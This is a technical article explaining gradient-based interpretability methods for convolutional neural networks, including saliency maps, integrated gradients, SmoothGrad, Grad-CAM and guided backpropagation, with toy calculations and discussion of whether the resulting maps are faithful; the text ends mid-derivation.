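# Gradient-Based Visualisation of CNN Neurons and the Reliability of Saliency Maps

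## CNN neurons and the three questions a picture can answer

A convolutional neural network (CNN) is a computer model that turns an image into a set of scores, usually one for each kind of object it can identify. It processes the image through layers of small filters, whose numerical settings, called weights, are learned from labelled photographs. A large CNN has tens of millions of weights, and hardly any of them means much on its own. Gradient-based visualisation methods produce pictures of what such a network responds to. Some pictures mark the parts of a photograph that affect a score. Others are synthetic images, computed to excite one unit inside the network or to reproduce the activity of a whole layer. Researchers developed most of these methods between 2013 and 2017, and have argued since then about how far to trust the results.

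One use for the pictures is debugging. In a demonstration in *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a small CNN learned to tell cats from cars on training photographs in which every car had a white square in one corner. It then scored 98.0% on a test set with the square and 63.0% on one without it. A map of the network's gradients peaked inside the square on 96.0% of the marked photographs, and on none of them for a CNN trained without the square. People also want to know whether they can trust a network in which nobody has planted a fault. *Visual Interpretability for Deep Learning* (Zhang and Zhu, 2018) describes a CNN that judged whether a face wore lipstick. Its score hardly changed when people masked the mouth or pasted in a different one. Scientists have another reason to look inside a network, which is to learn about nature. *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing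 What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) points out that many fields have kept to linear models, giving up some accuracy, because the coefficients are informative in this way.

### From pixels to a class score

A filter is a small grid of weights. The network slides it over the image, and at each position multiplies every weight by the pixel beneath it and adds up the products. The resulting grid of sums is the filter's feature map. Here is a nine-pixel image with a four-weight filter that responds to edges running from dark on the left to bright on the right:

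```
image       filter      feature map    after ReLU    after max-pooling
0  2  1     -1  1        5  -3         5  0          5
0  3  1     -1  1        3  -3         3  0
1  1  0
```

At the top left, the sum is (−1×0) + (1×2) + (−1×0) + (1×3) = 5. The right-hand positions give −3 because the image gets darker from left to right there. The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero. Max-pooling keeps the largest number in each small block. Here the block is the whole 2×2 grid, so a single 5 remains. Each number in these grids is the output of a unit, or neuron. Some authors also use "neuron" for a whole feature map, or channel.

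Suppose the final layer multiplies the pooled value, 5, by 0.4 for the class "boat" and by 0.2 for the class "horse". The results, 2.0 and 1.0, are the logits, or raw class scores. The softmax turns logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by their sum. This gives "boat" a probability of e² / (e² + e¹) ≈ 0.73 and "horse" a probability of 0.27.

Visualisation methods often start from the logit rather than the probability. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) gave the reason in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*: a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall. In the toy network, lowering the "horse" logit from 1.0 to 0 raises the probability of "boat" from 0.73 to 0.88, although the evidence for a boat is unchanged.

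Real CNNs repeat these steps through many layers, and a filter above the first layer spans all the feature maps of the layer below. The classic visualisation studies used a handful of networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs whose standard competition set has about 1.2 million images in 1,000 classes. AlexNet (2012) had five convolutional layers and about 60 million weights. VGG-16 is deeper and uses only small 3×3 filters. Inception, originally GoogLeNet, runs filters of several sizes side by side. ResNet-50 has shortcuts that add a block's input to its output, a design that made much deeper networks trainable. *Visualizing deep convolutional neural networks using natural pre-images* (Mahendran and Vedaldi, 2016) used AlexNet and two VGG-type networks, and *Feature Visualization* (2017) used GoogLeNet. Transformers have since displaced CNNs in some uses, so the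 founding results describe an older generation of models.

### One chain rule, two gradients

Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus from the network's output back towards its input. A pixel affects the feature map, which affects the pooled number, which affects the logit. The product of these effects is the gradient, the rate at which the logit changes when the pixel changes slightly.

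In the toy network, the "boat" logit rises by 0.4 for every 1 added to the pooled number. Max-pooling hands that 0.4 to the position that supplied the maximum, the top left of the feature map, and gives the other three positions zero. The ReLU lets it through because its input there was positive; a negative input would have blocked it. Below the ReLU lies a sum of products, weight times pixel, and here the calculation can go two ways. The effect of changing a weight depends on the pixel beneath it, while the effect of changing a pixel depends on the weight above it:

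```
gradient for the weights      gradient for the pixels
0   0.8                       -0.4   0.4   0
0   1.2                       -0.4   0.4   0
                               0     0     0
```

Training needs the gradient for the weights. It starts the backward pass from a loss, a number that measures how wrong the output was, and then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Starting from the loss changes only the number passed down the chain. If "boat" were the correct label and the loss were the usual one, the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability, the pooled number would receive −0.054 instead of 0.4, and every rule below that point would stay the same.

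Visualisation uses the gradient with respect to the pixels and leaves the trained weights unchanged. Brightening the central pixel by 0.1 raises the "boat" logit by 0.04, as the grid predicts. The prediction holds only for small changes. The bottom-middle pixel has a gradient of zero, but raising the pixel's value from 1 to 4 would increase the filter's response at the lower left to 6. Max-pooling would then select that response, and the logit would rise to 2.4.

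### Three questions

A saliency map answers the question *which pixels of this image matter to this output?* by giving each pixel a score. The simplest version is the absolute value of the pixel gradient above. "Matter" can mean either sensitivity or attribution. Sensitivity is how much the output changes when a pixel changes slightly. All four pixels under the winning filter position are equally sensitive, since each has a gradient of 0.4 or −0.4. Attribution divides the output's value among the pixels. The "boat" logit of 2.0 splits into 0.8 from the pixel of brightness 2 and 1.2 from the pixel of brightness 3, while the two black pixels get nothing because their brightness is zero. Both maps are correct, even though the black pixels score as high as the other two for sensitivity and zero for attribution.

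*What image would excite this unit most?* Activation maximisation, which many authors call feature visualisation, starts from noise or a blank image instead of a photograph. It computes the gradient of the unit's response with respect to the pixels, shifts the pixels in the direction that raises the response, and repeats. The toy filter's response keeps growing as the middle column gets brighter, so there is no best image unless brightness is limited. In a real network, limiting brightness is not enough. *Feature Visualization* reports that, without further constraints, the search ends in an image full of noise and fine repeating patterns that excite the unit strongly but resemble nothing in a photograph.

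The usual remedy is an image prior, a constraint that pushes the synthesised image towards looking natural. The prior can be a simple penalty on differences between neighbouring pixels or a second network trained to generate realistic photographs. Stronger priors give prettier pictures but make it harder to tell which parts came from the network under study and which from the prior.

*What does this layer retain of this image?* Inversion records a layer's activations for one photograph and then searches for an image that produces the same activations. Usually many images do. In the toy network, the pooled output is 5, and any image whose strongest dark-to-bright edge scores 5 would produce the same output, wherever the edge is. The pooled layer has kept the edge's strength but lost its position. Mahendran and Vedaldi study the images that share an activation pattern because the layer has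 discarded whatever varies among them.

They also showed that inversion and activation maximisation are one calculation with different settings. Write Φ(x) for the activations that an image x produces, Φ₀ for a target, and R(x) for the image prior, which is large when x looks unnatural. Both methods look for the image that minimises

R(x) + C · ℓ(Φ(x), Φ₀),

where the constant C sets how much the match counts against the prior. For inversion, ℓ is the distance between the activations of x and those of the original photograph. For activation maximisation, Φ₀ merely picks out the chosen unit, and ℓ is that unit's response with a minus sign, so that minimising ℓ maximises the response.

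An answer to one of the three questions is easy to mistake for an answer to another. If the image that most excites a "boat" unit contains waves, water can raise the unit's response. A saliency map is meant to show whether water mattered in a given photograph of a harbour. Inversion could recover the waves in perfect detail from an early layer without showing either of these things, because a layer can hold information that no class score uses.

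### Plausible and faithful

All these methods are post-hoc, meaning that they work on a trained network with fixed weights. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (2016) distinguishes post-hoc explanations from transparency, which it uses to mean some understanding of the model's mechanism, but adds that the distinction is not absolute. The survey *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) acknowledges that critics have often said post-hoc methods give false explanations.

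A false explanation can look convincing, and the terms for discussing this problem come from research on language models. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. For a CNN, a picture is faithful to the degree that it reflects what the network computes.

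Two classifiers can reach similar precision while relying on different parts of a picture. *Analyzing Classifiers* (Bach, Montavon and colleagues, 2015) compared a CNN with a Fisher vector classifier, an older, non-neural system that summarises local image features over the whole picture. On the "boat" class of PASCAL VOC 2007, a standard set of test photographs, the CNN reached an average precision of 77.20% and the Fisher vector classifier 70.88%. Attribution maps showed that most of the CNN's score came from the boat, while most of the Fisher vector classifier's score came from the water underneath. When Lapuschkin and colleagues gave both systems a photograph of a shipwreck on land, the Fisher vector classifier labelled it "aeroplane", while the CNN's map still showed support for "boat" in the outline of the wreck.

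Most viewers would accept a map for the Fisher vector classifier that neatly traced the hull, but it would be wrong. The map that highlights the water is faithful, even though it looks like a malfunction. A single shipwreck is thin evidence for that, but the same classifier failed a more direct test on horses. About a fifth of the horse photographs had a source tag in a lower corner. Cutting the tag out of one such photograph stopped the classifier from recognising the horse, and pasting the tag onto a picture of a sports car made it classify the picture as "horse". Interventions like these establish what a classifier depends on without relying on any map.

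The CNN did well in the boat comparison, but CNNs take shortcuts too. The same CNN recognised some aeroplanes partly by the padding added to make the photographs square, which for aeroplanes was mostly plain blue. A more recent case uses Waterbirds, a dataset of birds cut out and pasted onto new backgrounds. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), 95% of the waterbirds in the training set appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land, while the test set splits each kind evenly between the two backgrounds. Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, trained ResNet-50 on it and measured 93.6% accuracy overall, but 74.9% on the worst combination of bird and background. Without the 240 training images that showed a bird on the "wrong" background, the figures fell to 68.4% and 33.4%. A saliency map that outlined the bird in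 every picture would look right for both versions of the network, but it would hide how heavily the second relied on the background.

This is why Jacovi and Goldberg want human judgement kept out of any test of faithfulness. People who could tell whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model, and would not need the explanation. Explanations that help users do better work are not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon learn when to trust the model, even though the highlights had nothing to do with its reasoning.

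Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation simplifies, so it loses information and is bound to differ from the model on some inputs. Anyone who looks for a counterexample to a method will therefore find one. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model and task, or for a given region of inputs, and whether that is enough for the intended use. In 2020 they had no formal measure of this and left finding one as a challenge to the field.

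## Saliency maps: the gradient as a measure of sensitivity

The simplest saliency map is the pixel gradient, which takes one backward pass to compute and has no parameters to tune. Most later methods modify it. Simonyan and colleagues derived it from the case of a linear classifier, which needs no visualisation method because its weights already show how much each pixel affects the class score.

Suppose the score for class c were a linear function of the image. If I is the image written as one long list of pixels, the score is

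S_c(I) = w_cᵀI + b_c.

The score is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant. The weights explain the score because each one measures how sensitive the score is to its pixel. If one pixel has a weight of 3 and another a weight of 1, the same change in brightness affects the score three times as much at the first pixel.

A CNN has no list of pixel weights that holds for every image. Near one particular image I₀, though, the first-order Taylor expansion gives an approximate list. It replaces the network's score with the linear function that has the same value and slope at I₀:

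S_c(I) ≈ wᵀI + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀.

So w is the same pixel gradient as in the toy network. Large entries in w mark the pixels where a small change affects the score most. Simonyan and colleagues expected those pixels to lie on the object, a reasonable guess that does not follow from the derivation.

A colour image has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, so w has three entries per pixel. To get one score for the pixel in row i and column j, Simonyan and colleagues take the absolute value of each entry and keep the largest:

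M_ij = max_k |w_ijk|, where k runs over the colour channels.

A pixel with gradients of 0.1, −0.5 and 0.2 therefore scores 0.5. Dropping the sign loses information, but Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients and a white ball on a dark background has positive ones, although both are evidence for "ball". They found absolute values clearer on ImageNet, but suggest keeping the sign for MNIST, whose handwritten digits are always white. They also cap the values at the 99th percentile, because a few extreme pixels can otherwise leave the rest of the map almost black. These choices greatly affect how the map looks without changing the underlying gradient.

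Simonyan and colleagues tested their guess on the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet competition, where a system has to name an object and draw a box around it. They had trained their network only on class labels, without any boxes. They used the brightest 5% of each map as a sample of the object's colours and the dimmest 30% as a sample of the background's. GraphCut, a colour-segmentation algorithm, then used these samples to separate the object from the background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object. With five guesses per image, the error was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had full supervision. The group's own 2012 entry, also fully supervised, had an error of 50.0% on the same dataset.

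So the brightest pixels fall on the object often enough to be useful. The score is weaker evidence about the rest of the map, since GraphCut supplied the outlines. Simonyan and colleagues had added GraphCut because a map might cover only the most distinctive part of an object. A well-placed box also doesn't show that the map is faithful to the classifier. A faithful map for the classifier that recognised boats by the water would have highlighted the water and scored badly in this competition.

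### Sensitivity against attribution

In a linear model, both sensitivity and attribution come straight from the weights. The sensitivity to pixel i is w_i. The pixel's contribution to the score is w_i x_i, its weight times its brightness, and these contributions add up to the score, apart from the constant. The obvious way to carry contributions over to a CNN is to multiply the gradient by the input:

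x_i · ∂S_c/∂x_i.

This method, called gradient times input, is the one that split the toy network's "boat" logit into 0.8 and 1.2. Smilkov and colleagues point out two side effects. Where black is coded as 0, as in the toy network, a black ball on a white background always gets a value of 0 in the map, however much the network depends on it. Multiplying by the photograph also copies its edges into the map, which can make the map look sharper than the gradient itself.

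The product does not help at all when the gradient itself is zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a network with one input and one ReLU:

f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x).

The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, then stays at 1. At x = 2 a small change in x makes no difference, so the gradient is 0, and gradient times input is 2 × 0 = 0. Yet setting x to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. This problem is called saturation. The gradient correctly measures sensitivity, but anyone who read it as attribution would conclude that the network's only input contributed nothing to its output.

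Sundararajan and colleagues turned the example into a requirement. If an image differs from a reference image in a single feature and the two outputs differ, that feature must get a nonzero attribution. They named this requirement "sensitivity", which is confusing because a map of sensitivity in the ordinary sense fails it.

### Integrated gradients

Their own method, integrated gradients, deals with the flat stretch by also counting the gradients on the way there. It starts from a baseline image x′, usually black, and moves in a straight line to the photograph x:

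IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) · ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα.

F is the network's output, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photograph. The integral is the average gradient for pixel i along the line, and the factor in front is the total change in that pixel. In the saturation example, with a baseline of 0 and x = 2, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the line and 0 over the second. The average is 0.5, so the product is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole output.

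The attribution equals the output because integrated gradients satisfy completeness, which means that the attributions of all the pixels add up to F(x) − F(x′). This follows from the fundamental theorem of calculus, since adding up a function's slopes along a path gives the total change from one end to the other. In practice, a program approximates the integral with a sum, and if the attributions do not add up to F(x) − F(x′), the sum needs more steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the correct figure.

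Completeness fixes the total attribution but not how it is divided among the pixels. Take f = x₁x₂ at the point (1, 1), where the output is 1. Along the straight line from (0, 0), each input gets ½. If x₁ rises to 1 before x₂ starts to rise, the output stays at 0 until x₂ changes, so x₂ gets all the credit. Both routes satisfy completeness. Sundararajan and colleagues proved that the straight line is the only route that always treats interchangeable inputs alike. That is a good reason to prefer it among methods that follow a single route. Averaging over many routes, as the Shapley value from game theory does, can also treat such inputs alike but give different answers. For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), integrated gradients give x₁ all the credit, while the averaging method gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring the straight line is "somewhat subjective".

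The baseline matters just as much. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026), a survey of attribution methods and their mathematical assumptions, demonstrates this with the same product x₁x₂. Moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the attributions from ½ and ½ to 0 and 1, for the same function and input. Both results are correct, because each explains the difference in output from a different baseline.

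For photographs, Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline with a class score near zero and no visible content. The second condition matters because a photograph of a microscope with a tiny, carefully designed disturbance can score zero for "elephant" but would leave its own traces in the map. Both a black image and random noise meet these conditions, and they recommend black partly because it can give cleaner pictures of edges. However, a black baseline brings back the problem of the black ball. A black pixel does not differ from the baseline, so the factor in front of the integral is zero and the pixel gets no attribution. Adding a constant to every input causes further problems for baselines, which are discussed with the tests of input invariance.

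Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) and DeepLIFT aim to divide the output in a similar way, using a single backward pass. LRP starts from the class score and distributes it layer by layer, giving each unit a share in proportion to what it added to the sums above it, so the total stays the same at every layer. The attribution maps in the boat comparison came from LRP. DeepLIFT measures how much each unit's activation changes from its value on a reference input, and replaces the gradient in backpropagation with the ratio of two such changes. In the saturation example, with a reference of 0, the input changes by 2 and the output by 1, so the ratio is 0.5, and 0.5 × 2 again gives 1.

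### Where the noise comes from

Raw gradient maps are also grainy, with bright pixels scattered over the background as well as the object. Smilkov and colleagues suspected that the gradient changes too much between nearly identical images to mean much at any single one. In the toy network, for example, when the bottom-middle pixel gets bright enough for max-pooling to switch to the lower-left response, the gradient map suddenly moves down a row, even though the logit changes continuously.

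Smilkov and colleagues looked for the same thing in Inception v3. They moved from a photograph towards a copy with a trace of random noise, so faint that the two looked identical, and followed the gradient at one pixel. The network classified every image on the way correctly, while the pixel's gradient swung widely. Their remedy, SmoothGrad, averages the maps of many noisy copies:

M̂_c(x) = (1/n) · Σ M_c(x + ε), with a fresh ε drawn from N(0, σ²) for each of the n copies.

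They found that noise of 10% to 20% of the image's brightness range worked well, and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They compared the maps by eye on 200 random images and judged SmoothGrad more coherent than raw or integrated gradients, mostly where the object stood against a plain background. Guided backpropagation, which alters the gradient at the ReLU, gave the sharpest maps but failed on some images. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) still uses similar settings for SmoothGrad, with noise of 5% to 20% and about 50 copies.

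SmoothGrad does little to fix the saturation problem. If the noise in the example f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) has a standard deviation of 0.4, which is 20% of the range from 0 to 2, only about six in a thousand noisy copies fall where the function slopes. SmoothGrad would therefore give 0.006, whereas integrated gradients give 1.

In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) offer a deeper reason for the jumps. They built untrained networks that take a single number as input, with 200 ReLU units in each layer, and plotted the slope of the output at 256 points between −2 and 2. With one hidden layer, the slope changed gradually from one input to the next. With 24 layers, it looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the one before.

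They then proved that in a plain network the correlation between the gradients at two typical inputs is 1/2^L, where L is the number of layers between a unit and the output. After ten layers it is about 0.001. The correlation falls because each ReLU either passes the gradient or blocks it. Only half of the units that pass the gradient for one input also pass it for the other, so the proportion of routes that the two gradients have in common halves with every layer. In residual networks with batch normalisation, which rescales the values in each layer, the correlation falls much more slowly, roughly as 1/√L.

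This proof does not establish that shattering explains grainy saliency maps. It covers networks with random weights, and Balduzzi and colleagues expect training to reduce shattering. It also compares the gradients at two different inputs, whereas the grain in a saliency map is a difference between neighbouring pixels of one input.

#### Is the noise a fault of the method?

Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025), in *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, tested whether the grain in saliency maps depends on the network. If the grain were noise added by the method, as people often describe it, changing the network and keeping the method should make no difference. They trained CNNs that were identical except that some had a smoothed ReLU, which replaces the sharp corner at zero with a gentle bend. They measured the grain of each map by its "expected frequency",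 which is higher when brightness varies over shorter distances.

On Imagenette, a small subset of ImageNet, the raw gradient scored 0.390 for the ordinary ReLU network and 0.202 for the smoothed network. Applying SmoothGrad to the ordinary network lowered the score only to 0.286, so smoothing the network removed more grain than SmoothGrad, the best-known change to the method. The grain also increased steadily as the bend got sharper, on three datasets with ten random starts for each.

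Other changes to the network have similar effects. *Saliency strikes back* (2023) traced a jump in fine-grained variation to each max-pooling step in a network, and found less of it with average-pooling, which spreads the gradient over the whole block. Smilkov and colleagues got cleaner maps by adding noise to the training images. Mehrpanah and colleagues, however, found that depth had little effect on the grain, which is hard to reconcile with shattering as the main cause in trained networks.

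So the grain is a property of the network. Backpropagation computes the gradient exactly, and a ReLU network does respond in this jagged way to tiny changes. But the scattered pixels may not matter to the classification. In *Why are Saliency Maps Noisy?*, Kim, Seo and colleagues (2019) replaced the upper left corner of every training image in CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with a 10×10 patch of random pixels. The saliency maps still highlighted the patch, even though it contained no information about the class and the network's test accuracy hardly changed.

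Kim and colleagues conclude that saliency maps can be "untruthful", but their experiment doesn't show that. A nonzero gradient in the patch means that changing those pixels slightly would change the score slightly, and nothing in the experiment contradicts this. The patch was useless for the task, but it could still affect the network. A second experiment is more relevant. On 100 correctly classified images, they blanked out activations in the middle layers, and the correct class's lead shrank more when those activations belonged to the object than when they belonged to the background. Yet the network passed both kinds forward about equally often, as far as they could judge by eye. Kim and colleagues think the noise starts when irrelevant features get through the ReLUs, and that the small gradients of these features then grow on the way back to the pixels.

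The valid part of the complaint is that the gradient at one exact image poorly summarises how a network responds to changes large enough to see. SmoothGrad gives a better summary, but Sarpong and Commey show that averaging the signed gradients of noisy copies of the image gives the exact gradient of a different function, the network's score averaged over noisy images. The map is therefore a correct sensitivity map of a blurred version of the network. This no longer holds if a program takes absolute values before averaging.

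### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM avoids the grain by never going back as far as the pixels. It stops at the last convolutional layer, whose feature maps are small but still keep a rough record of where things are. An earlier method, CAM, did something similar for networks that end in average-pooling and one linear layer, and Grad-CAM extended the idea to other CNNs. With A^k for the k-th feature map and Z for the number of positions in it, the calculation is

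α_k = (1/Z) · Σ_ij ∂S_c/∂A^k_ij

L_ij = ReLU(Σ_k α_k A^k_ij).

Grad-CAM weights each feature map by its average gradient, adds the weighted maps together, and sets negative values to zero. It then enlarges this small grid to the size of the photograph, which is why Grad-CAM pictures show soft blobs.

Averaging the gradients can make Grad-CAM highlight the wrong place. In the toy network, only the top-left response, which is 5, has a nonzero gradient. That gradient is 0.4, so the average over the four positions is 0.1. Grad-CAM therefore gives 0.5 at the top left and 0.3 at the bottom left, where the response is 3, although the bottom-left response added nothing to the logit. HiResCAM, a variant, multiplies each response by its own gradient instead of the average, which gives 2.0 (the whole logit) at the top left and zero elsewhere.

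Mehrpanah and colleagues propose the "explanation gap" as a general measure of how far such methods depart from the network. They estimate it as the difference in expected frequency between a method's map and the raw gradient. On ResNet-50, the gap was 0.130 for Grad-CAM and 0.017 for SmoothGrad; on a vision transformer, it was 0.041 and 0.001 respectively. The gap is a limited measure of faithfulness because it compares how fine-grained two maps are but not where their bright areas lie, so a map that highlighted the wrong corner could have a gap of zero. It also uses the raw gradient as the standard, which makes sense for sensitivity but not for attribution methods.

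### Which properties each method satisfies

Sarpong and Commey sort attribution methods by the mathematical requirements they meet. The four that matter most here include completeness and the requirement from the saturation example, both described above. The third is that an input with no effect on the function should get an attribution of zero. The fourth, implementation invariance, is that two networks that give the same output for every possible input should get the same attributions, even if they are built differently. In the table, "depends" means that a method meets the requirement only for certain networks or in certain versions.

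| Method | Attributions add up | Credits an input that alone changes the output | Gives zero to an input with no effect | Same function, same map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | no | no | yes | yes |
| Gradient times input | depends | depends | yes | yes |
| SmoothGrad | no | no | yes | yes |
| Integrated gradients | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DeepLIFT | yes | yes | yes | depends |
| LRP | yes | depends | depends | depends |
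| Grad-CAM | no | depends | depends | depends |

Sarpong and Commey write that gradient times input attributions add up to the output only if the function is linear, but this condition is too strict. The toy network has a ReLU and max-pooling, yet its attributions of 0.8 and 1.2 add up to the logit of 2.0. The same is true of any ReLU network without added constants, because doubling the brightness of every pixel doubles its output.

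The entry for DeepLIFT is more doubtful. Sundararajan and colleagues, and later *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), hold that DeepLIFT and LRP fail implementation invariance. Sarpong and Commey call it conditional, and in one table credit DeepLIFT with the property under its standard "Rescale" rule. A pair of small networks from Sundararajan and colleagues decides the matter for DeepLIFT:

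f = ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂))

g = ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)).

f and g always give the same output, since both are zero whenever x₁ is below 1. At x₁ = 3 and x₂ = 1, the output is 1. With a reference of (0, 0), the Rescale rule attributes 1.5 to x₁ and −0.5 to x₂ in f, but 2 and −1 in g. Integrated gradients give 1.5 and −0.5 for both. The Rescale rule therefore does not guarantee invariance, even in a plain ReLU network.

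This difference is a problem if the goal is to find out how the output depends on the pixels, because the same function should give the same answer. It may be acceptable if the goal is to find out how a particular network arrives at its output, since f and g do so by different steps. Grad-CAM depends on the network's internals by design, because it uses the feature maps of a chosen layer.

Integrated gradients are the only method in the table with a "yes" in every column, but the four requirements do not determine a single correct map. The method meets them with a black baseline, a grey one or a blurred copy of the photograph, and each baseline can produce a different map. The requirements also do not cover whether a map changes when someone scrambles the network's weights, which has to be tested by experiment. Sarpong and Commey therefore ask researchers to report the choices behind a map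 along with the map. For integrated gradients on ResNet-50, their example lists the class score, the blur used for the baseline, the straight path and its 200 steps.

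## Deconvnet and guided backpropagation: why altered gradients redraw the input

Unlike Grad-CAM, the deconvnet and guided backpropagation go back to the pixels, yet they produce clean pictures with recognisable outlines. They do this by changing how the backward pass treats a ReLU, so the result at the pixels is no longer a gradient. The change also makes the pictures depend much less on the class they are meant to explain.

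### Running the network in reverse

In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) wanted to see which pattern in a photograph had caused a particular activation deep inside a CNN. Their tool, the deconvnet (short for deconvolutional network), starts with an ordinary forward pass. It then keeps one activation in the layer of interest, sets the layer's other activations to zero, and works back towards the pixels in three steps per layer.

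The first step is unpooling. Max-pooling discards the position of the maximum, so the forward pass stores that position in a "switch", and the deconvnet puts each value back in its stored position. The second step is rectification, which sets negative values in the returning signal to zero. Zeiler and Fergus reasoned that feature maps are never negative after a ReLU, so their reconstructions should not be either. The third step applies transposed filters, which multiply each value by the filter's weights and spread the results over the positions the filter covered.

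In the toy network, the pooled number was 5. The switch sends it to the top left of the feature map, rectification leaves it alone because it is positive, and the filter spreads it over four pixels:

```
-5   5   0
-5   5   0
 0   0   0
```

This is the pixel gradient on a different scale. Simonyan and colleagues showed that backpropagation also uses the switches and the transposed filters, so a deconvnet differs from backpropagation only at the ReLU. That difference has no effect in the toy network because no negative number reaches the ReLU in the backward pass.

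Zeiler and Fergus projected the nine strongest activations of each feature map back to pixels. For one feature map in the fifth layer, the nine image patches seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted grass in the background. They also used such projections to redesign AlexNet.

As a check, they slid a grey square over a photograph and recorded how strongly a feature map responded. The response fell sharply when the square covered the region that appeared in the projection, and they took this as validation of the method. The result is good evidence that the projection was in the right place but weaker evidence about its details, because covering a dog's face would lower the response whether the projection had isolated the features that mattered or merely copied the face.

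### Three rules for one ReLU

In *Striving for Simplicity*, Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues (2014) trained a CNN without max-pooling, so the deconvnet had no switches and failed to produce recognisable pictures for the higher layers. They argued that a unit in a high layer responds to many different patterns, so there is no single picture to draw unless the backward pass includes information about the particular photograph. Ordinary backpropagation adds this information at every ReLU by blocking the gradient wherever the forward input was negative.

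They therefore combined the two rules and called the result guided backpropagation. With y for the number that entered the ReLU on the forward pass and R for the gradient arriving from above, the three rules are:

| Method | What it passes down | y = 2, R = 3 | y = 2, R = −3 | y = −1, R = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True gradient | R if y > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | −3 | 0 |
| Deconvnet | R if R > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
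| Guided backpropagation | R if y > 0 and R > 0, otherwise 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |

When y = 2 and R = −3, the unit is active and a stronger response from it would lower the class score. The true gradient keeps the −3 as evidence against the class, but both altered rules replace it with zero. When y = −1 and R = 3, the unit is inactive, so a small change in its input would not affect the score, but the deconvnet still passes the 3 down.

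Springenberg and colleagues deleted the negative values to remove units that lower the activation under study, and they stated that neither altered rule computes a true gradient. To compare the two methods, they added max-pooling to the trained network so that the deconvnet would have its switches. Guided backpropagation gave clearer pictures than the deconvnet and worked equally well with and without switches. It also did better on a network that had used max-pooling from the start.

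Grün, Rupprecht and colleagues (2016) treated the sharpness as progress in *A Taxonomy and Library for Visualizing Learned Features in Convolutional Neural Networks*. They compared several methods on VGG-16 and reported that guided backpropagation gave the sharpest pictures of the features "important for the classification". They also applied it to four networks, using two photographs, and observed that the more accurate networks gave more sharply focused features. Neither comparison tested whether the classification depended on the sharp features.

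### The same picture for every class

If a map shows why a network scored a photograph highly for "tabby", the map for an unrelated class should look different. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) tested this in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations*, using a trained VGG-16 and a photograph of a tabby cat. They made maps for the highest-scoring class and several others picked at random. The raw gradient map was noisy and changed greatly from class to class. The deconvnet and guided backpropagation gave much cleaner pictures of the cat, which hardly changed between classes.

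They then measured the effect on 10,000 ImageNet photographs. For each photograph, they picked two classes at random and calculated the distance between the maps for those classes. The average distance was much larger for the raw gradient than for either altered method. This shows that the altered maps are insensitive to the class, but it is weaker evidence that the gradient map is informative about the class. Two unrelated noise patterns are also far apart, and the raw gradient had a large average distance even in a VGG-16 that had not been trained to distinguish classes.

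In another experiment, they changed a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but VGG-16 now classified it as "busby", a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed considerably, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation maps still showed the panda almost exactly as before.

### Why random filters return the input

Nie and colleagues explained these results with a theorem about an untrained network. The network has one convolutional layer with N filters, a ReLU, and a fully connected layer that produces the logits. Its weights are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean zero, so it has no bias towards any class or kind of image. Guided backpropagation still returns approximately the input image, whichever logit it starts from.

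A small example shows why. Take a patch of two pixels with brightness 2 and 0, and eight filters of two weights each. Four of the filters respond to the patch with a value of 2:

```
filter      response    "boat" weight    "horse" weight
(1,  1)        2              1                -2
(1, -1)        2              1                -1
(1,  2)        2             -1                 1
(1, -2)        2             -2                 1
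```

The other four are the same filters with all signs reversed. They respond with −2, so the forward ReLU blocks them. The true gradient for "boat" is the sum of the four active filters, each multiplied by its "boat" weight, which is (−1, 2). For "horse" it is (−1, −1). Guided backpropagation drops the negative weights, so it adds (1, 1) and (1, −1) for "boat", and (1, 2) and (1, −2) for "horse". Both sums equal the patch, (2, 0), even though the two classes use different filters.

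These filters cancel exactly because they come in tidy pairs. In the random network the cancellation is approximate. Write p for a patch, wᵢ for the i-th filter, and vᵢ for the weight that connects that filter's response to the chosen logit. At this patch, guided backpropagation draws

Σᵢ max(vᵢ, 0) · wᵢ, summed over the filters with wᵢ · p > 0.

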